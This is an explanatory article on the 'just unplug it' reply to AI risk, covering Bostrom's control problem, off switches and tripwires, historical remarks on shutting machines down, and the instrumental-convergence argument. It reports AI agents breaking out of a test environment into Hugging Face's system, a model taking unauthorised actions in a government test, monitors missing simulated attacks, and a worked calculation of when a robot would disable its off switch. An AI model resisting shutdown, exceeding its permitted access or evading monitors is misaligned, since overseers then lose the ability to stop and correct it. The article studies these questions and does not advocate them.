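# "Just unplug it": the off-switch reply to AI risk and misreadings of the control problem

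## What is the control problem, and what does "just unplug it" claim?

"Just unplug it" is a common answer to the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous. People who give this answer reason that computers need electricity and people control the supply, so someone can switch a machine off however clever it gets, and dangerous AI is therefore no serious problem. The reply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power in 1951, though he didn't put much faith in it. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, called it perhaps the most common response among AI researchers.

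### The problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) set out the worry at book length in *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. The definition leaves open how anyone would build such a system and whether it would be conscious.

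Bostrom worries about the goals such a system might have. His stock example, repeated in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), is a superintelligence that aims to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. The goal isn't malicious, but a system powerful enough to get its way might use the atoms in human bodies to make more paperclips. It might get rid of people first, since they could stop it making paperclips by switching it off. Bostrom thinks that most goals would lead to similar outcomes if a capable enough system pursued them to the end.

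The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Bostrom describes it using an idea from economics: a principal, such as an employer, appoints an agent to act in the principal's interest, but the agent may do something else. Whoever funds an AI project faces this risk from both the programmers and the system itself. The programmers may be careless or disloyal, which ordinary management can deal with through background checks, version control and independent auditors. Bostrom thinks ordinary methods are inadequate for controlling the system. Engineers usually test a new product in the laboratory, release it gradually and stop if trouble appears. But a system capable of strategic planning could behave well only because it was being tested, so a clean record would prove little. He adds that people must have a working method of control before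 the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could block attempts to introduce one.

The control problem is broader than the problem of stopping a machine. A switch that always works lets people stop a machine from doing further harm, but it doesn't make the machine do what they meant while it is on.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it aims at

Capability control, one of Bostrom's two classes of possible solutions, limits what a system can do. The simplest example is boxing, or containment, in which the builders isolate the system from the outside world. They give it no robot arms or network connection and let it communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper. Bostrom would also put a metal mesh around the computer, because a program might be able to send radio signals by moving electrons through its circuits in a particular pattern. He notes that this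 risk would have been easy to overlook and wonders how many similar ones remain. The gatekeeper is another weak point, since a very persuasive system might talk or trick a person into letting it out. Tighter isolation also makes the system less useful, and a completely isolated system would have no effect on the world.

An off switch, broadly defined as any way for people to stop a running system, is also a form of capability control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, lists shut-off mechanisms under that heading in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The closest equivalent in Bostrom's chapter is the tripwire, a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on a system and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. One version is a fake internet socket on a boxed machine, which shuts down if the system tries to use the socket.

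Motivation selection, the other class, shapes a system's goals so that it does not aim to do harm even where it could. For example, the builders of an oracle, Bostrom's term for a system that only answers questions, might give it a small goal: answer one question truthfully, using a stored body of information and a fixed number of computing steps, and then terminate. To ask a second question, they would reset the machine and run it again. If this worked, the machine would not resist being switched off, because stopping would be part of its goal. John Danaher notes two problems with this approach in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), part of his summary of the book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. Making sure an answer is correct could require vast resources, and the machine would have to understand a small impact in the same way as its makers.

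Bostrom does not expect capability control to last. In the book he calls it "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", without saying how long "temporary" is, because people will eventually have to get a superintelligence's motivation right unless they plan to keep it bottled up forever. He thinks such measures are useful during development. Physical confinement is easy to arrange, combines with most other methods and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe of its own, though it may encourage a false sense of security. He was blunter in an interview for Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, where he said that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". The two statements are compatible if the first is about the development period and the second is about a system that is already superintelligent,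 which is roughly how the magazine presents them. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is not a long-term solution, but he cites only one work for this, the same one from which he takes his two categories.

Boxes and switches would have another limitation even if no machine ever escaped. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, observes that most of these methods stall a superintelligence without giving people a safe way to use its full powers. Someone less careful could then build an unrestrained one and overtake it. The guide concedes that this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained system might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

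### What there is to switch off

An AI model today consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer stores as files. To run the model, computers in a data centre load a copy of the weights and use them to calculate each response. Many copies of a popular model run at once, often in several data centres. When developers connect a model to software that lets it run programs, browse the web or send messages, it becomes an agent, which can act on the world without a body.

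### Five assumptions

Spelled out, the retort says that if an AI system becomes dangerous, people will stop it before it does serious harm, and that dangerous AI is therefore no serious problem. The existence of a plug does not establish the first part of this. The argument also needs five assumptions:

1. People notice the danger in time.
2. Someone has the authority and the will to act.
3. The switch reaches every running copy.
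4. The machine does not prevent it.
5. The cost of stopping is bearable.

Suppose an office mail server starts sending junk to every customer. Complaints arrive within minutes, before the fault has done lasting harm. The company's technician has permission to turn the server off and every reason to do so. There is only one server, in a cupboard down the corridor. Its mail program has no model of the technician or of what a shutdown would mean, so it does nothing to resist. The shutdown leaves the office without email until after lunch. All five assumptions hold, though nobody in the office would think of them as assumptions.

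The retort sounds obvious because it matches most people's experience of faulty computers. People stop misbehaving machines every day, so anyone who rejects the retort needs to explain which assumption would fail, and why. But that experience comes almost entirely from machines that could not have planned around the switch, and mostly from cases where an hour's interruption did little damage.

Some of the assumptions are stronger than they seem. "In time" means before the system has done harm that stopping it cannot undo, such as sending the junk mail. The second assumption covers what people do after the switch has worked as well as before. Bostrom points out that a tripwire can work as designed and still add no safety if impatient managers turn the system back on unchanged or after only a token change. "Off" is also ambiguous when a model runs as many copies. Stopping one copy leaves the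 others running, and anyone with access to the saved weights can start the model again.

The assumptions can also pull against each other. The science writer Brian Clegg, whose review *Superintelligence 13* quotes, felt that Bostrom had not thought enough about the basic ways to pull the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. This is a sensible way to strengthen the third assumption. An operator who cuts the supply does not need to know which computer in the building holds which copy. But the same operator also cuts off everyone else who depends on that station, so the gain in reach comes at the expense of the fifth assumption. (It does nothing about a copy that draws its power from somewhere else.)

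All five assumptions have to hold together. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all five holding would be about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The numbers are only an illustration, and independence is doubtful. A system able to plan against the switch might also be able to hide the danger or persuade the person in charge to wait, and then the first two assumptions would fail along with the fourth.

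How much this matters depends on what the speaker is claiming. The claim that an off switch is worth having, and will deal with most faulty systems, requires the assumptions to hold only most of the time. But if the speaker uses the switch as a reason to dismiss the control problem, the assumptions must hold for a superintelligence, on every occasion when failure would be catastrophic.

### Three claims in one phrase

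People who say "just unplug it" may be making any of three claims about the control problem, and they do not always say which.

People who say "just unplug it" may mean that the control problem does not exist. On this view, a computer is an appliance, and the idea of one that people could not control is confused. Russell lists some arguments of this kind that he has heard from AI researchers, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and he thinks they hardly merit refutation. A more serious version holds that nobody can build a superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report from the AI100 organisation that Russell quotes, says that no race of superhuman robots is "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell complains that the report offers no argument for this. If that claim were true, the off switch would hardly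 matter, because there would never be a superintelligence to switch off.

They may mean instead that a machine could be dangerous but that the problem is easy to solve because people already have the remedy. Clegg's power station is one example of this view. Another comes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom the reading-group guide also quotes. Kelly says that if AI systems make decisions people dislike, people will change the algorithms, as they would with any other engineering problem. He expects machines to make mistakes, even big ones, and trusts that with the whole world watching, people will keep correcting them.

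Or they may mean that the problem is far off, and that an ordinary switch will do for any machine likely to exist soon. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. Whether a distant date is reassuring depends on how the time left compares with the time a solution would take. Russell gives the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, which nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on. Asked in 2014 how long it would be before a machine became superintelligent, Bostrom began his answer with "Nobody knows". He told Popular Science that research on the control problem should begin at once for that reason, and because nobody knew how hard the problem was either.

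Someone can consistently hold that the control problem is both easy and far off, but not that it is both nonexistent and easy to solve. A person who switches between these claims mid-argument has changed the subject. Evidence that superintelligence is possible would count against the claim that the problem doesn't exist, but not against the claim that it is easy. Evidence that superintelligence is close would also count against the claim that the problem is far off, but would not show that it is hard. Taken literally, "just unplug it" is the claim that the problem is easy because the remedy is simple and people already have it. That claim rests on the five assumptions tested in the following sections.

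## Who has said that a dangerous machine can be switched off, and what did they mean?

Few of the well-known remarks about switching off a machine are full versions of the "just unplug it" reply to AI risk. Turing mentioned the power supply while talking about human pride, Barack Obama was joking, and Bill Gates was describing the AI models of 2026, which he considers dangerous anyway. Context matters because people can use the same words to propose a safety plan or to end a conversation.

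### Turing, Wiener and Good

The BBC broadcast Turing's talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. It went out on the Third Programme, a radio service for serious music, literature and talks. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the audience for a typical broadcast there at around 90,000. Five British computing pioneers, including Turing, spoke in the series. Listeners were repeatedly assured that computers were not the "electronic brains" of the newspapers, but Turing, unlike the other speakers, argued that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain.

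He mentioned turning off the power near the end, after he had dealt with the rational objections and turned to why people simply dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He said that such a machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought that humanity would feel greatly humbled.

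Turing therefore mentions the power switch as a concession in a sentence about humiliation, and he did not consider whether cutting the power would work. Russell's reading, that Turing did not put much faith in the idea, is fair but goes a little beyond his sentence. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a plainer statement from the same year. Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

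Turing thought the danger from machines was "remote but not astronomically remote". He compared it to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede people, which nobody worries about because their intelligence has hardly increased in all the time people have lived with them. He thought the danger from machines was nearer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. The version Russell quotes leaves out the pigs, the rats and the millennium, so the danger sounds more urgent than Turing made it.

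Jones found only one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong in The Listener, a BBC weekly. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine too, but said it didn't frighten him. He thought the idea rested on a misuse of the word "think".

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), treated switching off as a practical problem. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal Science, adapts a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. It begins with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. Many people concluded that a machine must always remain open to human interference, and on that basis had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". This is close to the "just unplug it" reply, and Wiener's complaint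 suggests that it was already common by 1960. Turing had attacked the same belief in his talk, pointing out that people can give a machine its orders without knowing the consequences.

Wiener answered that people can stop a machine before it does harm only if they know the harm is coming, and that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. When a machine handles data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators, who can have a working switch and not know that they need it, to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body.

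This argument applies even if the machine is no cleverer than people and doesn't resist them. One of Wiener's examples is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The owner could go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production, even though he could have closed the factory on any day of those six months. The factory needn't be especially fast, because the delay is in learning that nobody wants the bottles. Wiener was also thinking of machines that learn. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, draughts programs could beat the people who had written them, and he thought that designers would understand less and less of how such machines reached their conclusions.

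Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In Bostrom's later terms, he looked to motivation selection because capability control might come too late. He did not expect obedience to come easily, observing that a slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient but cannot completely have both.

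In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine", roughly what Bostrom calls a superintelligence, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo discussion of the paper, people who quote this sentence often leave out the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening line, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

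Good therefore favoured building the machine, but his condition gives the retort little support. On his account, people would not need to know how to control the machine beforehand, because it could tell them. That works only if the machine is already willing to help, and Good does not explain in that sentence what would make it docile. Bostrom instead puts the method of control before the superintelligence.

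### Obama's power cord

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of WIRED and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI. They met at the White House, and MIT News reported that WIRED published the interview online on 12 October.

Obama distinguished between specialised AI, which does particular jobs, and generalised AI, which he associated with science fiction. Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future* reproduces his description of the science-fiction version, in which computers become smarter than people, decide that people aren't much use, and either drug them into contentment or keep them in a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*. His science advisers had given him the impression that this was still a fairly long way off. He discussed specialised AI seriously, as something already part of people's lives, often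 without their noticing.

Later, when the subject was general AI again, Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it out of the wall when the moment came. It would be unfair to quote this as a president's plan for dealing with superintelligence. The joke works because everyone recognises the picture of one machine with one cord and a person beside it who knows when to pull. That picture already includes most of the five assumptions.

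### A common remark with few names attached

The main evidence that experts use the retort seriously is Russell's 2019 remark on how often AI researchers say "we can always just switch it off". He had not done a survey, and his phrase "perhaps the most common response" reads as an impression.

He also names nobody who said it. The sceptics he does name made other arguments, none of which depends on an off switch. Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker argued that machines will not seek power unless people build that drive into them, and Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. The claim that the retort was the most common reply therefore rests on the word of one opponent, though a well-placed one. It is plausible, since quick answers to conference questions seldom reach print, but it is hard to check.

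Helen Greiner, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, came close to the off-switch reply at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). She said robots were not going to hurt people, because an unsafe robot would be scrapped or returned to its maker, or someone would be sued. If a Roomba gets uppity, she said, "you just give it a whack". This is a persuasive description of the vacuum cleaner market, but Greiner didn't extend it to general AI. Her reason not to worry about general AI was that it was very far away and would need inventions that nobody could schedule.

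Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, went further at the same event eight years later (American Museum of Natural History, *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, 2026). He said there was plenty of evidence that even if superintelligence arrived, "it can be contained and it can be driven". He expected AI systems to control other AI systems, and said that people should stop and regulate the technology if it failed to reflect human values. He was relying on containment more than on an off switch, and his approach makes the safety of one AI system depend on the reliability of another.

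The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson chaired both debates. In 2018 an audience member asked him whether it would be murder to pull the plug on a sentient AI that was trying to kill you. Tyson passed the question to the physicist Max Tegmark, who replied that the law already lets the police stop a human attacker. The questioner assumed that pulling the plug would work and asked about the ethics of doing it.

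Tyson's own position is harder to place. According to InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*, he told a technology conference that AI needed some checks and balances, but dismissed the idea of machine overlords ruling the world. Someone can doubt the danger without having a view on whether a dangerous machine could be switched off, so these remarks don't show that he gave the off-switch reply and later withdrew it. He should not be counted among those who think a switch is enough, because in 2026 he called for a treaty banning superintelligence.

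### Trump and Gates in 2026

An interviewer on Fox Business asked President Donald Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and the channel aired his reply on 15 April 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes the reply as "there should be" in *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*. It is unclear from the quotation whether he meant safeguards or a kill switch. Either way, saying that there should be a safeguard does not imply that people already have an adequate one.

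The institute is a think tank that opposes building highly superhuman AI, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the answer. He said that advanced systems need a robust off switch and that software alone would not provide it, so developers should build chips with a means of stopping a model. Aguirre plainly considers dangerous AI a serious problem. People who reject the "just unplug it" reply often want an off switch too, which is different from relying on one.

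Trump sounded more confident in September. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quotes him as saying that we "always have something to stop them", by which he meant "a little gear" that would deal with a robot he didn't like. Axios does not give the occasion, and the tone is playful. Taken at face value, though, the remark is the off-switch reply. In April he had wanted a safeguard, and now he was promising that a working one would always exist. He was describing a robot, a single object that people can see misbehaving. Axios says that a powerful AI system, by contrast, runs on many computers, with "no single plug to pull".

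In July, between the two remarks, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the incident led to new calls for oversight, including bills that would require developers to have a kill switch.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Kristen Welker of NBC that AI systems were "not yet at the point" of taking over computers by themselves in a way that nobody could stop. He added that this debate "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". On their own, these remarks sound as if Gates dismissed AI risk because the systems can still be switched off.

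The rest of the interview, broadcast on *Meet the Press* on 27 September, rules out that reading. Gates said that AI was already powerful enough "to drive events that cause a billion deaths" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). He was worried about people who might use it to do harm. Two days later he told the New York Times that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions. He considered this risk imminent and the loss of control over AI a longer-term risk.

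A kill switch does little to prevent misuse. If a customer is using a model to design a pathogen, the model may be working normally and will stop on command, but the company has no reason to stop it unless it knows what the customer is doing. Gates therefore wanted the government to require monitoring, with records that would let the authorities see how people use the models. Wiener had made much the same point about factories and fast machines when he argued that a switch is useful only if someone has the information to know when to use it.

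Osmonbekov combines two of Gates's points, writing that Gates thinks a kill switch is insufficient because AI cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown. But a switch should work on a machine that cannot resist, so this reason supports the opposite conclusion. Gates's remarks make better sense as two separate claims, that present systems do not resist shutdown in a way that people cannot overcome, and that the most urgent danger would remain even if they never did.

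### Which claim was each person making?

The table matches each statement to the nearest of the three claims: that the control problem does not exist, that it is easy, or that it is far off. Several statements match none of them.

| Statement | Nearest claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | None | He raised the danger himself, though he thought it remote |
| Armstrong, 1951 | Does not exist | He held that machines cannot think in the proper sense |
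| The public attitude that Wiener criticised, 1960 | Does not exist | People believed that machines could never escape human direction |
| Wiener, 1960 | None | He warned that people might act too late |
| Good, 1965 | None | He made the benefits conditional on a docile machine |
| Obama, 2016 | Far off | The remedy he mentioned was a joke |
| Greiner, 2018 | Far off | Her confidence about faulty products was a separate point |
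| The researchers Russell had heard, by 2019 | Easy | They treated the switch as a sufficient remedy |
| Schmidt, 2026 | Easy | He expected containment to work, with regulation in reserve |
| Trump, April 2026 | None | He said what ought to exist |
| Trump, September 2026 | Easy | He promised that the means to stop a machine would always exist |
| Gates, 2026 | Far off | This covers loss of control only; he considered misuse imminent |

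Some of these classifications are debatable. Armstrong was reviewing a talk about whether machines can think, and might have said something different about whether they could be dangerous. Gates said "not yet" without giving a date, so "far off" may overstate how much time he thinks there is.

Only two entries in the table clearly offer the switch itself as the answer, one from researchers whom Russell does not name and one from a president speaking playfully. This doesn't make the retort a straw man, since Wiener and Russell complained about very similar attitudes 59 years apart and neither had an obvious reason to invent them. But people seem to say it far more often than they defend it. None of the speakers in the table explained how the switch would reach every copy of a system or who would decide to use it, so a critic has to supply a better version of the retort to judge it fairly.

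### The retort at its strongest

Gates's wording suggests what that version would be. It concerns present systems and makes no prediction about superintelligence:

The AI systems of 2026 run on computers that people control. No one has shown that any of them can take over other computers and keep running there despite determined efforts to stop it. So if one of these systems starts behaving dangerously, people can shut it down before they permanently lose control.

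This is much more defensible than "we can always just switch it off", because it omits the word "always" and the suggestion that AI can do no serious harm. A person could accept all of it and still share Gates's fear of bioterrorism.

Practical evidence supports the claim that a dangerous machine can be switched off. Axios notes that companies can turn off the servers that run their models, even if there are many of them. They can also stop an agent without cutting the power. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to act, so it should work whether or not the agent complies. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must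 then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule makes stopping the default, which supports the assumption that someone will be willing to act.

Developers have also stopped work when something went wrong. Osmonbekov reports that by the end of September 2026 OpenAI had paused the training of its models twice in less than three months while it investigated how to prevent rogue behaviour. Anthropic had temporarily halted the training of some unreleased models after its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. These cases partly support the retort. But a pause in training delays a future product, while shutting down a model that customers already depend on would cost more, and these cases do not show that a company would do that as readily.

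The evidence is weaker on whether people would notice the danger in time. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, introduced after the agents broke into Hugging Face's system, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios also reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only on some runs, and 20 never. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures are not an estimate of how much misconduct goes unnoticed in ordinary use. They do show that an operator with a working off switch might not know that it needed to be used.

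The Hugging Face incident also affects how much comfort to take from Gates's statement. He described a system that both takes over computers on its own and cannot be shut down. The agents did something like the first part when they got into a system they had no permission to use. Nothing in the reports suggests that people were unable to stop them once they knew, so the statement still holds, but only because of the second part, and it was about September 2026. People who rely on it need to check it again with each new generation of models. They cannot use it to show that the control problem is easy, because that problem concerns machines more capable than the ones they are checking.

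## Why would a machine that fears nothing resist being switched off?

The retort assumes that the machine will not prevent its own shutdown. The main reply is that a machine could have a reason to resist without fear or any will to live, as long as it works towards an objective and can tell that it will fail if someone turns it off. HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, tells the astronaut who is disconnecting it that it is afraid. Nobody expects that of ordinary software, so the retort's assumption would look safe if resistance required fear.

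The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility of deliberately building a machine without them.

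Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that is off plays no chess, so by its own scoring any action that lets people turn it off is a very bad one. Omohundro told his listeners that they might expect to just unplug it, but that it would try to stop them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from his website, reports that roboticists often answer nervous onlookers' questions about safety with "We can always unplug it!", but it names none of those roboticists. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while adults at some of his lectures had stood up and screamed at him.

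The argument has four steps:

1. The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its objective.
2. It is less likely to achieve the objective if someone switches it off.
3. It can work this out, and it has some way of making a shutdown less likely.
4. Measured by the objective, using that way gains more than it costs.

If all four hold, the system will resist, and staying on has become an instrumental goal. Popular versions tend to stop after the second step, as though the other two followed from it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Bostrom's more careful wording from 2012, that under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would still "care instrumentally to some degree" about it.

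### A cup of coffee in numbers

Russell gives the example of a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. According to Scientific American, such a robot would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere.

Suppose the robot scores 1 for a delivered cup and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch with no penalty and no chance of failure, its expected score is 1, so it disables the switch.

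Now suppose that tampering sets off an alarm 15% of the time, and that staff then shut the robot down. The expected score for tampering is 0.85, which is less than the 0.9 for leaving the switch alone, so the robot leaves it alone. It makes the same choice if tampering always works but the designers deduct 0.2 for it, because the expected score for tampering is then 0.8.

Let *V* be the value of success, *p* the chance of a shutdown if the robot does nothing about the switch, *q* the chance of a shutdown if it tampers, and *c* any other cost of tampering. The robot resists when

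(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*.

No term in this formula represents a feeling. The robot complies if tampering would not make a shutdown less likely, or if it would lose more by tampering than it could gain. But a deterrent that works for one job may not work for another. The deduction of 0.2 is enough when the most the robot can gain is a tenth of a cup of coffee. If the job is worth 100 and the risk of interruption is still 10%, tampering that always works and has no other drawback gains the robot 10 before the deduction, so 0.2 is too small to deter it.

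Russell made a stronger claim in a public argument on Facebook in 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy model in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He said the robot will necessarily press the button, and that this "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation". He was right about the model, because when *q* and *c* are both zero, any positive *p* is enough to make the robot press the button. But in the model the button never fails and pressing it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, and a critic would want to question whether either would be true of a real machine.

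### "Unless we build these emotions into them"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that AI systems will have no self-preservation instinct unless people build one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell answers that a machine doesn't need a built-in instinct to preserve itself, because staying on is a subgoal of almost any objective people give it. This answers LeCun well but only partly addresses Pinker's point, which was about machines that want to depose their masters, because a machine could guard its switch without wanting to rule anyone.

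LeCun knew the argument about subgoals, and in the Facebook debate he gave better objections to it. One was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and anyone can turn it off. That is correct, because *V* has fallen to zero. But it doesn't help a person who wants to stop the robot on its way to the kitchen, and many valuable jobs, such as running a warehouse, never end.

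His main objection was that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. A car without brakes would kill people, he said, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" On this view, the logic is sound but the fourth step won't hold, because designers will penalize resistance enough to outweigh any benefit to the machine. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that a coffee robot should know that coffee isn't worth a life. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one at a time, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before getting it right.

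LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, when the side effects became clear. Russell said that this supported his point, since a very powerful system had been given the wrong objective. Both were partly right. People chose a bad objective, and they were later able to replace it because the ranking software could not interfere with the engineers who rewrote it.

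LeCun eventually attributed the disagreement to the risk of accidentally building powerful systems whose bad objectives were "(somehow) un-modifiable". The instrumental argument is an explanation of how that could happen. A system that expects its makers to change its objective may have the same reason to stop them as to stop someone from unplugging it, since either would make it less likely to achieve its current objective.

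He also objected that almost no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems carried out their tasks without referring to any objective. That was a fair description in 2019, but by 2026 developers routinely run models as agents that plan and act over many steps. Part of the objection still holds, because a trained model need not calculate expected scores as the coffee robot does. If it doesn't, whether it resists being switched off depends on what it learned in training.

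Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that LeCun and his co-author Tony Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Alex Turner, who later proved theorems on the subject, wrote in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, posted as TurnTrout, that the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is a system's best strategy, or that a system learns to seek it. His complaint is reasonable, because LeCun kept saying that people could avoid the bad case and Russell kept saying that it was possible, and both can be true.

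### Goals with limits

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, raises a different objection. It argues that an algorithm's goal means nothing outside the space of options it searches. A chess program searches only chess moves, so it cannot prefer to stop a technician from switching it off. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly observes that no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate.

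This defeats Omohundro's example if the robot is a chess engine with an arm attached, but not the general argument, which is about systems that choose among actions in the world. An agent that can run programs and send messages has many more options, some of which affect whether it stays on.

The Human Progress essay proposes that designers of those systems, too, make every goal conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues it only while running and always subject to new instructions. Designers might add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. In the coffee example, this is a stronger deterrent than a fixed deduction because the robot loses its whole reward, however large. But the rule punishes only resistance that somebody detects. It also has to become the system's actual objective, and training doesn't always produce the objective designers intended.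 In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The essay's claim that intelligence does not inevitably produce a drive for self-preservation is well founded, and Omohundro allows for it with the qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted." The essay and Omohundro differ over how hard the drive will be to counteract, which is a question about design.

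### Would a clever machine see the harm?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to the argument on different grounds, saying that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing.

Russell replies that the machine may understand perfectly well what people mind. If its objective leaves out something that people value, damage to that thing still doesn't count as a problem by the machine's own measure. He is relying on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell says that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

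The logic is sound, but it assumes that the machine gets its objective first and its understanding separately. Developers of language models do not write an objective as a formula and give it to a machine that knows nothing else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) improves on Brooks here by testing an example from Russell, in which a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can run trials. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best. It refused, and replied that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that a system able to understand instructions this well is much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal with monstrous results.

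That is evidence against Russell's picture of how the mistake would happen. It is weaker evidence about how a model would act, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation might behave differently when it has a task to finish and is about to be shut down, and only experiments can settle whether it would. Still, critics of the "just unplug it" reply can no longer assume that an advanced machine will interpret its orders like a malicious genie.

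### From "useful" to "worth doing"

The general claim behind the argument is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental ones. Several philosophers have examined this claim since 2024, though they do not all attack the same premise.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. To predict what a machine will do, we have to know the drawbacks and the alternatives as well as the benefits. In the coffee example, this is the difference between the first two steps and the fourth.

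Some people answer that the costs of resisting will be small for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that this assumes something about the machine's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. That objection applies to *c*, which depends on what the machine values, but not to *q*, the chance that resistance fails, which depends largely on ability.

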